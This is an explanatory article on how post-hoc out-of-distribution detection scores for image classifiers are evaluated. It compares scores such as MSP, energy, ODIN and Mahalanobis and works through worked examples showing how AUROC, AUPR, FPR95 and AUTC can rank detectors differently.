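# How out-of-distribution detection scores are evaluated

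## What is being evaluated, and the choices an evaluation makes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. One common approach computes a single number for each input from the trained classifier, without changing the classifier, and treats a low number as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. These numbers are called post-hoc scores. Researchers have published many of them and compare them by how well each separates images of the training classes from images of other things. The ranking depends on the choice of networks, images and metrics, and a score that comes first under one set of choices can come last under another.

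Take a classifier for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. The classes include the zebra and leave out the giraffe. A user who submits a photograph of a giraffe still gets one of the 1,000 labels back, because the arithmetic of the last step allows nothing else. For an input $x$ the network produces one real number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

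$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These add up to one across the known classes, so no share remains for "none of these".

A classifier often gives one class a high probability even when the input, such as a giraffe, belongs to none of its classes. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that confidently classifies a picture of a crab as "clapping", though its training set contains no crab-related concept. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

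A score and a threshold together let the system decline to label an input. Let $S(x)$ be a score that tends to be higher for inputs like the training data. The system accepts $x$ and returns the label if $S(x)\ge\lambda$, and otherwise declines, perhaps handing the case to a person. People usually set $\lambda$ by scoring a batch of familiar images and picking the value that 95% of them reach. By construction, the system then declines one familiar image in twenty. This does not control how many giraffes it accepts, because no giraffe images were used to set $\lambda$. The purpose of an evaluation is to estimate that kind of error before deployment.

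### Two kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes in the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. OOD inputs are also called outliers. Some papers start with a broader definition, as the word "distribution" suggests. For example, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) first defines OOD as everything outside the support of the training data, then restricts its study to ID and OOD inputs that have no labels in common.

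That restriction selects semantic shift, in which the image shows a new class, such as the giraffe. In covariate shift, the image looks different but the class stays the same, as in a charcoal drawing of a zebra or a photograph of one taken through a scratched lens. Under the definition above, both zebra images are ID, and a detector that rejects them has made a mistake, however little they resemble the training photographs.

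The literature has not been entirely consistent about whether out-of-distribution inputs must belong to new classes. Krumpl and colleagues mention sensor corruptions alongside novel object categories when they explain why detection matters. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's original experiments used a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, with product reviews as the outliers. Product reviews are also positive or negative, so the subject matter changed while the classes stayed the same.

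*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes OOD detection from two related tasks. Misclassification detection looks for wrong answers on ID inputs, such as a zebra labelled as a horse, while in selective classification a model abstains on difficult ID inputs. In practice the three tasks are hard to keep separate, because a low softmax probability can come from an OOD input, such as a giraffe, or from a difficult ID input, such as a blurry zebra.

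### The scores

A post-hoc score is a number computed from a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. Many scores need a pass over the training images to collect statistics, and some have constants to choose.

Scores differ mainly in which part of the network they use. The network computes a feature vector $h(x)$ just before the logits, and in the small ResNet-18 this vector has 512 entries. The last layer then computes the logits $f(x)=W^\top h(x)+b$, with one weight vector per class. With 10 classes, this layer reduces 512 numbers to 10 and loses much of the information in $h(x)$.

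The oldest score, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p(y=k\mid x)$, which uses only the outputs. When many classes look alike, the softmax can spread a familiar image's probability over several of them, which lowers the maximum. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed the maximum logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$, which skips the normalisation. They measured both scores by AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the two scores were nearly equal, at 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit. With hundreds of classes, the gap could exceed 10 points on individual outlier sets.

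The energy score is a smooth version of the maximum logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, with the sign that makes familiar inputs score high, as $\ln\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. The three output scores obey a simple identity:

$$\ln \mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_k f_k(x)-\ln\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The log of MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score. Familiar images tend to have high values of both, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between them and outliers. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number from the SVHN dataset with nearly the same top probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

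ODIN, introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ and shifts every pixel of the image by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top softmax probability. They try values of $T$ up to 1,000. The score is the maximum softmax probability of the shifted image. The shift tends to raise this score more for ID images than for outliers.

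Another group works on the features. For the Mahalanobis score, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all classes. The score is the negative distance to the nearest cloud:

$$\max_c\; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

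The full Mahalanobis method also perturbs the input slightly, much as ODIN does, and takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers and 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted, the plain formula detected 54.51% of the SVHN images and the full method detected 96.42%. In a results table, "Mahalanobis" could refer to either version.

The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption on their own features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that it failed. They scale every feature vector to length one, giving $z=h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and use $-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$ as the score, where $z_{(k)}$ is the scaled feature vector of the $k$-th closest training image. They set $k$ to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which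 has 100 classes.

GRAM (Sastry and Oore, 2019, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*) computes correlations between pairs of channels at every layer and records, for each class, the smallest and largest value of each correlation over the training images. If the classifier labels a test image a dog, correlations outside the range for dogs suggest that the image is out-of-distribution. The score is the total excess, rescaled layer by layer and negated.

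The remaining scores combine features and outputs. ViM starts from the few directions in which the training features vary most, and measures how much of $h(x)$ lies outside them. Wang and colleagues' score is equivalent, after a change of sign, to

$$\ln\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}-\alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert$$

where $r(x)$ is that leftover part and $\alpha$ is a constant that brings it to the scale of the logits. This is the energy score minus a penalty. Their reason for combining the two is that each half has blind spots. Scores that use the features and ignore the classes did well on pictures of textures and worse on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, where telling an outlier from a known class can come down to fine detail.

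ReAct, ASH and SCALE alter the features and then compute a score, usually the energy, from the resulting logits. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) caps feature values at a threshold $c$, set to the 90th percentile of values on ID data. Outliers tend to trigger a few abnormally large values, which the cap limits. The cap also lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but one can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the uncapped features. ASH, as Krumpl and colleagues describe it, prunes some feature values and rescales the others.

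### The steps of an evaluation

Nearly every comparison of these scores follows the same sequence.

1. Fix a backbone, the trained network from which all the scores will come.
2. Compute each score on a test set of ID images.
3. Compute it on several sets of OOD images.
4. Take the ID set together with one OOD set (a dataset pair) and reduce the two piles of scores to a metric. Do this for every pair.
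5. Average the metric over the pairs.
6. Rank the scores.

The practice goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 ICLR paper. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with taking outliers from existing datasets, at a time when much earlier work relied on poor or proprietary data. Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when one kind of input is much more common, so they reported AUROC and AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), neither of which requires a threshold. ODIN, presented at ICLR a year later, added the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), which here is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet crops as outliers, ODIN raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1% and lowered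 FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. The improvement looks much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC, although both metrics were computed from the same scores on the same images.

Evaluations have since grown larger. Krumpl and colleagues used the public benchmark software OpenOOD to test 21 scores on 56 versions of one architecture, ResNet-50, against eight outlier sets, for a total of 9,408 combinations. They concluded that no method was best in every case.

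Each step in the sequence is a choice that can change how the scores rank, and the first is the backbone. Sun, Guo and Li tested MSP and Mahalanobis on two ImageNet networks with the same four outlier sets. On ResNet-50, MSP had the better average FPR95 (lower is better), at 66.95% against 87.43% for Mahalanobis. On MobileNet-v2, a lighter network for mobile devices, Mahalanobis did better, at 63.60% against 73.51% for MSP. But MSP had the higher average AUROC on both networks.

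The ID test set includes images that the classifier gets wrong, and giving those images low scores lowers a detector's measured performance. Krumpl and colleagues therefore compute AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. Methods also differ in how their constants are set. ODIN's $T$ and $\varepsilon$ were chosen using 1,000 images held out from each outlier set, while the basic energy score has nothing to tune, so a table that includes both compares a method tuned on outlier images with one that was not.

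The choice of outlier sets probably distorts comparisons between scores most visibly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of the KNN paper, Mahalanobis accepted 9.24% of the SVHN house numbers as in-distribution, against 54.41% for energy. On Places365, a collection of scenes, Mahalanobis accepted 83.50% and energy 42.77%. If the paper had left Places365 out of its five outlier sets, the average FPR95 would be 26.6% for Mahalanobis and 36.8% for energy. If it had left out SVHN instead, the averages would be 45.1% and 33.9%. Either list of four would have passed as a reasonable benchmark, but Mahalanobis wins on the first and energy on the second.

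Results on the same outlier sets can be combined in more than one way. Hendrycks and Gimpel pooled the sets into one for a row called "All", so larger sets counted for more. Later papers mostly take a plain mean over sets, so ImageNet-O, with 2,000 images, counts as much as OpenImage-O, with 17,632. The comparison can also depend on which metric is averaged. Over all five outlier sets in the KNN paper, Mahalanobis and energy nearly tie on mean FPR95, at 37.94% and 38.02%, but energy leads on mean AUROC, 93.05% to 86.50%.

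## How AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 are computed, and why they can disagree

The Mahalanobis and energy scores can nearly tie on FPR95 but differ clearly on AUROC, because each metric depends mainly on different parts of the ID and OOD score distributions. AUPR also depends on the number of images in each set.

### Counts and rates

Fix a threshold and take ID as the positive class. An accepted ID image is then a true positive (TP) and a declined one is a false negative (FN). An accepted outlier is a false positive (FP) and a declined one is a true negative (TN). Three rates follow from these counts:

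$$\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \mathrm{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of ID images that the detector accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outliers that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID. TPR depends only on the ID images and FPR only on the outliers. Precision depends on both, so adding more outliers of the same kind lowers it even though the detector has not changed.

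Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a formal objective for OOD detection in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind the current version of the OpenOOD benchmark. The detector should minimise the "open space risk", which is $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{TPR})$ in the notation above. This equals one minus precision when ID images and outliers are equally common. The risk is a poor measure on its own because a detector can often bring it close to zero by accepting only the few most familiar images. Zhang and colleagues note that people more often use metrics such as AUROC in practice.

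### The metrics on nine scores

Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and gives four outliers the scores 7, 4, 2 and 1. Lowering the threshold from the top, one image at a time, produces this table:

| Threshold | Image at the threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | ID | 1/5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | ID | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | outlier | 2/5 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
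| 6 | ID | 3/5 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | ID | 4/5 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 4 | outlier | 4/5 | 2/4 | 4/6 |
| 3 | ID | 1 | 2/4 | 5/7 |
| 2 | outlier | 1 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| 1 | outlier | 1 | 1 | 5/9 |

**AUROC.** The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. As the threshold falls, each ID image moves the curve up by 1/5 and each outlier moves it right by 1/4, so the area consists of four columns, each 1/4 wide. The column for the outlier at 7 has height 2/5, the one for the outlier at 4 has height 4/5, and the last two have height 1, so AUROC is $(0.4+0.8+1+1)/4=0.80$.

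Counting pairs gives the same number. There are $5\times4=20$ ways to pick one ID image and one outlier. The outlier at 7 scores below two of the ID images, the outlier at 4 scores below four, and the other two score below all five. That makes $2+4+5+5=16$ correctly ordered pairs out of 20, or 0.80. The two calculations agree because the height of each column is the share of ID images that score above that outlier. In general,

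$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(S_{\mathrm{ID}}>S_{\mathrm{OOD}})+\tfrac12\,P(S_{\mathrm{ID}}=S_{\mathrm{OOD}})$$

where the second term counts each tie as half a correct pair.

**FPR95** is the share of outliers accepted at the highest threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID images. Accepting four of the five ID images gives only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 3, the lowest ID score. The detector then also accepts the outliers that score 7 and 4, so FPR95 is 50%. In a large test set, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the ID scores, so it depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images.

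**AUPR-In.** This is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with ID as the positive class. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each ID image's own score:

$$\frac{1+1+\tfrac34+\tfrac45+\tfrac57}{5}=0.853$$

Joining the points of the curve with straight lines and taking the area under them gives 0.835 on the same nine scores. The difference between the two conventions shrinks as the test set grows, but on a small test set the choice of software can affect the result.

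For **AUPR-Out**, the outliers are the positive class, and the detector flags images from the lowest score upwards. The precisions as each outlier is flagged are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 0.830.

A score that carries no information about whether an image is familiar has an expected AUROC of 50%, an FPR95 of about 95%, and an AUPR about equal to the share of positives in the test set. All three metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so replacing MSP with its logarithm, for example, changes none of them. For the same reason, they don't measure whether a threshold chosen on one set of images will work on another. The threshold-sensitivity metric AUTC addresses this weakness.

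### Two detectors that swap places

For an example where the metrics disagree, suppose two detectors both give ID images scores that follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Detector A gives outliers scores with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. Detector B gives them scores with mean −3 and standard deviation 2, so its outlier scores are further from the ID scores on average but more spread out. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

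For AUROC, take a random ID score minus a random outlier score. The difference is also normal. For A it has mean 2 and variance $1+1=2$, and for B it has mean 3 and variance $1+4=5$. AUROC is the chance that the difference is positive:

$$\text{A: }\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi(1.414)=92.1\%,\qquad \text{B: }\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt5}\right)=\Phi(1.342)=91.0\%$$

For FPR95 with ID positive, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is −1.645 for both detectors. That is 0.355 standard deviations above A's outlier mean and 0.678 above B's:

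$$\text{A: }1-\Phi(0.355)=36.1\%,\qquad \text{B: }1-\Phi(0.678)=24.9\%$$

A is ahead on AUROC by about one point, and B is ahead on FPR95 by eleven.

Now make the outliers the positive class. The threshold has to catch 95% of them, so it sits 1.645 standard deviations above the outlier mean. For A that is $-2+1.645=-0.355$, and for B it is $-3+2\times1.645=0.290$. FPR95 becomes the share of ID images that score below this threshold, which the detector would wrongly flag:

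$$\text{A: }\Phi(-0.355)=36.1\%,\qquad \text{B: }\Phi(0.290)=61.4\%$$

Exchanging the roles of the two distributions leaves A's figure unchanged, because A's distributions have the same shape, but more than doubles B's. The AUPR values below come from numerical integration, with equal numbers of ID images and outliers.

| Metric | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92.1% | 91.0% | A |
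| FPR95, ID positive (lower is better) | 36.1% | 24.9% | B |
| FPR95, outliers positive (lower is better) | 36.1% | 61.4% | A |
| AUPR-In | 92.2% | 85.6% | A |
| AUPR-Out | 92.2% | 93.4% | B |

The two ROC curves cross at a threshold of −1, where both detectors accept 84.1% of ID images and 15.9% of outliers. When the detectors accept the same share of ID images, B accepts fewer outliers than A if that share is above 84.1%, and more if it is below. AUROC averages over the whole curve, and A's is slightly higher. FPR95 uses a single point on the curve. With ID images as the positive class, that is the point where the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and B is better there. With outliers as the positive class, it is the point where the detector accepts 5% of outliers, and A is better.

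Each of the other metrics depends mostly on one end of the score range.

- FPR95 with ID positive depends on the least familiar-looking ID images, which set the threshold, and on how many outliers score above them. B does well because most of its outliers are far below that point.
- FPR95 with outliers positive depends on the most familiar-looking outliers. B's wide spread puts 5% of its outliers above 0.290, which is higher than the average ID score.
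- AUPR-In gives extra weight to the top of the range, where a few high-scoring outliers do most damage. Above a score of 2 there are 2.28% of the ID images, 0.62% of B's outliers and 0.003% of A's. Accepting only images above 2 gives a precision of 99.9% for A and 78.6% for B.
- AUPR-Out gives extra weight to the bottom. Half of B's outliers score below −3, where there are almost no ID images (0.135% of them). Only 15.9% of A's outliers are that low.

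The metrics also disagree in published results. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. On resized TinyImageNet images, ODIN lowered FPR95 from the MSP baseline's 45.6% to 25.5%. AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%, and AUPR-Out rose from 89.9% to 93.6%, but AUPR-In fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%. On iSUN, a set of scene photographs, FPR95 fell from 40.6% to 21.3%, while AUPR-In again fell slightly. A reader who saw only AUPR-In would conclude that ODIN did not help. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's constants to minimise FPR95, which may partly explain why that metric improved the most.

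The metrics can also disagree about which outliers are harder to detect. Using MSP on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.3% for images of Gaussian noise and 72.2% for resized TinyImageNet images, which suggests that the noise is easier to detect. But the noise is much harder to detect by FPR95, which is 99.2% for the noise and 79.2% for TinyImageNet. A random score would have an FPR95 of about 95%.

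A likely explanation is that the noise images all receive nearly the same score. Suppose their scores fill a band too narrow to contain any ID score, with 15.7% of ID images below it and 84.3% above. AUROC would then be 84.3%. Only 5% of ID images score below the FPR95 threshold, so the whole band would be above it and FPR95 would be 100%. By the same reasoning, AUPR-Out would be about 69%, close to the reported 70.9%. The detector would accept all of the noise at the usual threshold, but it would reject all of it if the threshold were raised to accept 84% of ID images instead of 95%.

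### Detection error

Some older tables have a further column, the detection error, which is the chance of a wrong decision when ID images and outliers are equally common. Liang and colleagues define it at the threshold where TPR is 95%:

$$P_e=0.5\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})+0.5\,\mathrm{FPR}=2.5\%+0.5\times\mathrm{FPR95}$$

Detection error at 95% TPR, with both classes weighted equally, is the average of the 5% miss rate and FPR95, so it adds no information beyond FPR95. A baseline FPR95 of 34.7% becomes a detection error of 19.9%, and a perfect detector still scores 2.5%.

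DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, use the same name for a different quantity. They take the lowest error over all thresholds:

$$\min_{\delta}\left\{0.5\,P_{\mathrm{ID}}(S\le\delta)+0.5\,P_{\mathrm{OOD}}(S>\delta)\right\}$$

This version can reach zero but cannot exceed 50%, because setting the threshold below every score accepts every input, which is wrong half the time. The fixed-threshold version can exceed 50%, and was 52.1% for the Gaussian noise images above.

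Detector A has an error of 20.6% under the first definition and 15.9% under the second, while detector B has 15.0% and 14.6%. B is better under both, but its lead shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.3 when each detector may use its best threshold. DeVries and Taylor present their metrics as the established ones and cite Liang and colleagues for them, so a reader could easily compare the two columns of errors without noticing that the definitions differ.

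### Which class counts as positive

FPR95 is easier to misread, because papers still differ on whether ID or OOD data is the positive class. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive and describe FPR95 as the probability that the detector mistakes an outlier for an ID image. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) also treats ID as positive, and defines FPR95 as the fraction of outliers accepted as ID at the threshold that correctly classifies 95% of the ID data.

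Other recent work uses the opposite convention. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes FPR95 as the number of normal (ID) samples wrongly labelled OOD when the model detects 95% of the OOD samples. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines it as the rate at which ID samples are misclassified as OOD.

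OpenOOD belongs to this second group. Zhang and colleagues state that they treat outliers as positive and ID images as negative, citing general machine learning practice and Hendrycks and Gimpel's original paper. An FPR95 that follows their definition is a share of ID images, while ODIN's FPR95 is a share of outliers, so the two do not belong in the same table.

A reader also can't convert one number into the other from a published table, because they describe different points on the ROC curve. The conversion requires the whole curve or the raw scores. Confusing the two numbers would be harmless for detector A but would change detector B's result by 36 points.

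Making outliers the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, because the same pairs remain correctly ordered. Making only one of these changes is a programming error that turns an AUROC of 92.1% into 7.9%, which is easy to spot. AUPR does depend on which class is positive, and papers name its two versions differently. Liang and colleagues call them AUPR-In and AUPR-Out, while Li and colleagues call them AUPR-S and AUPR-E. A table with a single column headed "AUPR" is ambiguous unless the text names the positive class.

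If ID images are the positive class, people can set the threshold in practice, because they have ID images to set it on. The 95% figure then carries over to deployment as long as the ID distribution stays the same. If outliers are the positive class, the threshold depends on the outliers in the test set, and it may not catch 95% of another kind of outlier. This convention suits settings where missing an outlier is the more serious mistake, because it fixes the share of outliers caught. However, the threshold can depend on very few images, which increases its sampling error. Five per cent of the 655 outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k is about 33 images, while 5% of the 48,365 ID images that Rozumnyi and colleagues use is about 2,400.

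### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of the positive class among all inputs. Write $\pi$ for the share of outliers, and take outliers as the positive class, so that recall is the share of outliers flagged and the false alarm rate is the share of ID images flagged. Then

$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{recall}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{recall}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Recall and the false alarm rate are each computed from one class only, so they do not depend on the ratio of ID images to outliers. AUROC and FPR95 are computed from these rates, so they do not depend on the ratio either. Precision and AUPR both change with $\pi$.

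Take detector A, with the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, where it wrongly flags 36.1% of ID images. If half the inputs are outliers, precision is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.361}=72.5\%$$

and if 1% of inputs are outliers, it is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.361}=2.6\%$$

In the second case, 100 of 10,000 images are outliers. The detector catches 95 of them but also flags about 3,580 ordinary images, so almost all the flagged images are false alarms. The AUROC is 92.1% in both cases.

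In a benchmark, $\pi$ is an accident of how many images somebody collected. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for ImageNet uses two outlier sets that are hard to tell from the training classes, NINCO with 5,879 images and SSB-hard with 49,000. Fi-ImageNet-1k has 655. Against the same 48,365 ID images, the AUPR-Out of a score with no information would be

- $655/(655+48{,}365)=1.3\%$ on Fi-ImageNet-1k,
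- $5{,}879/(5{,}879+48{,}365)=10.8\%$ on NINCO,
- $49{,}000/(49{,}000+48{,}365)=50.3\%$ on SSB-hard.

An AUPR-Out of 40% would be about thirty times the chance level on the first set and below chance on the last. The chance level also depends on the size of the ID set. On NINCO, it is 11.6% with the 45,000 ID test images of the OpenOOD benchmark instead of 48,365.

Rozumnyi and colleagues report only FPR95 and AUROC, which do not depend on the size of the out-of-distribution set. They describe their dataset as 3.8 times as challenging as NINCO based on FPR95 values, so the ninefold difference in size between the two sets would not distort the comparison.

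*What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) tests detectors on graph data, meaning networks of linked items such as papers that cite one another. ODIN performs close to chance on several of the datasets, with AUROCs of 49.72% on Pubmed, 49.87% on Cora and 51.71% on Coauthor. Its AUPRs on the same three are 4.83%, 26.08% and 56.37%, a spread that presumably reflects how common the positive class is in each. Detectors that work better than chance are affected too. MSP has nearly equal AUROCs on Pubmed (78.80%) and Citeseer (77.69%), but AUPRs of 28.37% and 51.43%.

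Averaging AUPR over several outlier sets therefore also mixes numbers with different baselines. The simplest fix is to use the same $\pi$ for every set and compute precision from the formula above, using each set's recall and false alarm rate. This gives the AUPR each set would have if they all contained the same proportion of outliers.

### Is AUPR the better metric when outliers are rare?

Many papers recommend AUPR for imbalanced data, and Li and colleagues call it particularly useful for such data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detecting faults while a trained agent lands a simulated spacecraft, recommends reporting it alongside AUROC because anomaly labels are often imbalanced. The observation behind this advice is sound. When 1% of inputs are outliers, 97% of detector A's alarms would be false. Its AUROC of 92.1% does not reflect this, but a metric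 built on precision does.

It does not follow that AUPR ranks detectors better in such cases. A little algebra shows what it does. Let $T$ be the score of a randomly chosen outlier, and use that score as the threshold, so that the detector flags everything at or below $T$. Let $a(T)$ be the share of ID images flagged and $q(T)$ the share of all inputs flagged. The precision formula above is the same as $1-(1-\pi)\,a(T)/q(T)$. Averaging over outliers gives

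$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[a(T)\big],\qquad \text{AUPR-Out}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{a(T)}{q(T)}\right]$$

AUROC and AUPR both average the false alarm rate over the outliers. AUROC weights every false alarm equally, while AUPR divides that rate by the share of inputs flagged so far, so false alarms among the first few images flagged lower AUPR much more than those further down the list. This weighting becomes extreme when outliers are rare.

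If outliers are 1% of inputs, detector A's AUPR-Out is about 27% and detector B's is about 60%, although A still has the higher AUROC. At the threshold where each detector catches half of the outliers, A flags 2.3% of ID images and B flags 0.135%. This gap of about two points in the false alarm rate has little effect on AUROC, but precision is 18% for A and 79% for B, which has a large effect on AUPR. At the threshold where each catches 95% of the outliers, A flags 36.1% of ID images and B flags 61.4%. This 25-point gap has a much larger effect on AUROC, but it hardly affects AUPR because precision is 2.6% for A and 1.5% for B.

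Which detector is better depends on how people will use it. The following counts are for 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers.

| | Ordinary images flagged by A | Ordinary images flagged by B |
|---|---|---|
| Catching 50 outliers | about 225 | about 13 |
| Catching 95 outliers | about 3,580 | about 6,080 |

B is the better choice for a team that can check only a hundred images a day, and it has the higher AUPR. If the system must catch nearly every outlier and can tolerate many false alarms, A is better despite its lower AUPR. Outliers make up 1% of inputs in both rows, so their rarity alone does not determine which detector is better.

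The argument from imbalance also doesn't apply to many of the tests that use AUPR. Yang and colleagues test on equal numbers of ID and OOD graphs. For their main results, Mittag and colleagues pair every anomalous score with a normal score from the same moment in a fault-free run, so the classes are balanced and the chance level of AUPR is about 50%. Any difference between the two metrics in those results comes from the weighting. Their best detector, built on a learned model of the lander's motion, leads the runner-up by 3.5 points on AUROC (87.4% against 83.9%) but by only 0.4 points on AUPR (85.1% against 84.7%). A method that accumulates small deviations over time has the lowest AUROC, at 49.5%, but a higher AUPR than the detector with the next-lowest AUROC (55.6% against 53.0%).

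AUPR is therefore a reasonable choice when reviewers will look only at the most suspicious inputs and $\pi$ matches the share of outliers expected in use. When neither is known, reporting the false alarm rate at one or two stated levels of recall is more direct, because readers can then work out the precision for the share of outliers they expect.

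## What AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 leave out

AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 compare ID images with outliers by the order of their scores. They don't measure how precisely the threshold must be placed to separate the two groups, or whether the classifier labeled the accepted ID images correctly. Researchers have proposed a replacement metric for each omission, but each replacement has its own weaknesses.

### The threshold

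An AUROC of 100% means that at least one threshold separates the ID images from the outliers perfectly. That threshold may sit in a very narrow gap, and a deployed system has to fix one value before it meets its first outlier. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, therefore plot the two error rates against the threshold. With ID as the positive class, these are the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of ID images declined. For scores between 0 and 1, their metric is the mean of the areas under the two curves, which they call the area under the threshold curve (AUTC):

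$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\frac12\left(\int_0^1 \mathrm{FPR}(\lambda)\,d\lambda+\int_0^1 \mathrm{FNR}(\lambda)\,d\lambda\right)$$

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every ID image a score of 1 and every outlier a score of 0 has an AUTC of 0, and a random detector has an AUTC of 0.5.

The formula reduces to something simpler. An outlier with score $s$ gets through at every threshold from 0 up to $s$, so it adds $s$ to the first area. An ID image with score $s$ is turned away at every threshold above $s$, so it adds $1-s$ to the second. Averaging over the images gives

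$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\frac12-\frac12\left(\bar S_{\mathrm{ID}}-\bar S_{\mathrm{OOD}}\right)$$

where $\bar S$ is a mean score. AUTC depends only on the distance between the two means.

Take two detectors, each scoring three ID images and three outliers.

| | ID scores | Outlier scores | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.20 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Detector D | 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 | 100% | 0.46 |

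C and D also have perfect AUPR and FPR95, and neither makes a mistake at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.45, D accepts two of its three outliers, and at 0.55 it rejects two of its three ID images. C makes no mistakes at either threshold. Most people would rather deploy C, but AUTC is the only metric in the table on which C scores better.

However, D's narrow gap depends on the scale of its scores. Replacing each of D's scores $s$ by $1/(1+e^{-100(s-0.5)})$, an increasing function, keeps the images in the same order, so AUROC stays at 100%. The ID scores become 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998, the outlier scores become 0.002, 0.018 and 0.119, and AUTC falls from 0.46 to 0.05. D now looks better than C, although it can make the same decisions as before.

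Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations. This is a serious limitation for post-hoc scores. Energy and Mahalanobis scores have no fixed range, so evaluators must choose how to map them to the interval from 0 to 1, and that choice affects the result. ODIN's scores do lie in that interval, but they barely vary at a temperature of 1,000. With 10 classes and a top logit 20 above all the others, the top probability is only 0.102, against a minimum of 0.100. On that raw scale, every ODIN detector would have an AUTC of almost exactly 0.5. Also, a threshold set at a percentile of the ID scores moves with them under any increasing transformation, so the width of the gap between ID and OOD scores on the original scale doesn't affect the decisions.

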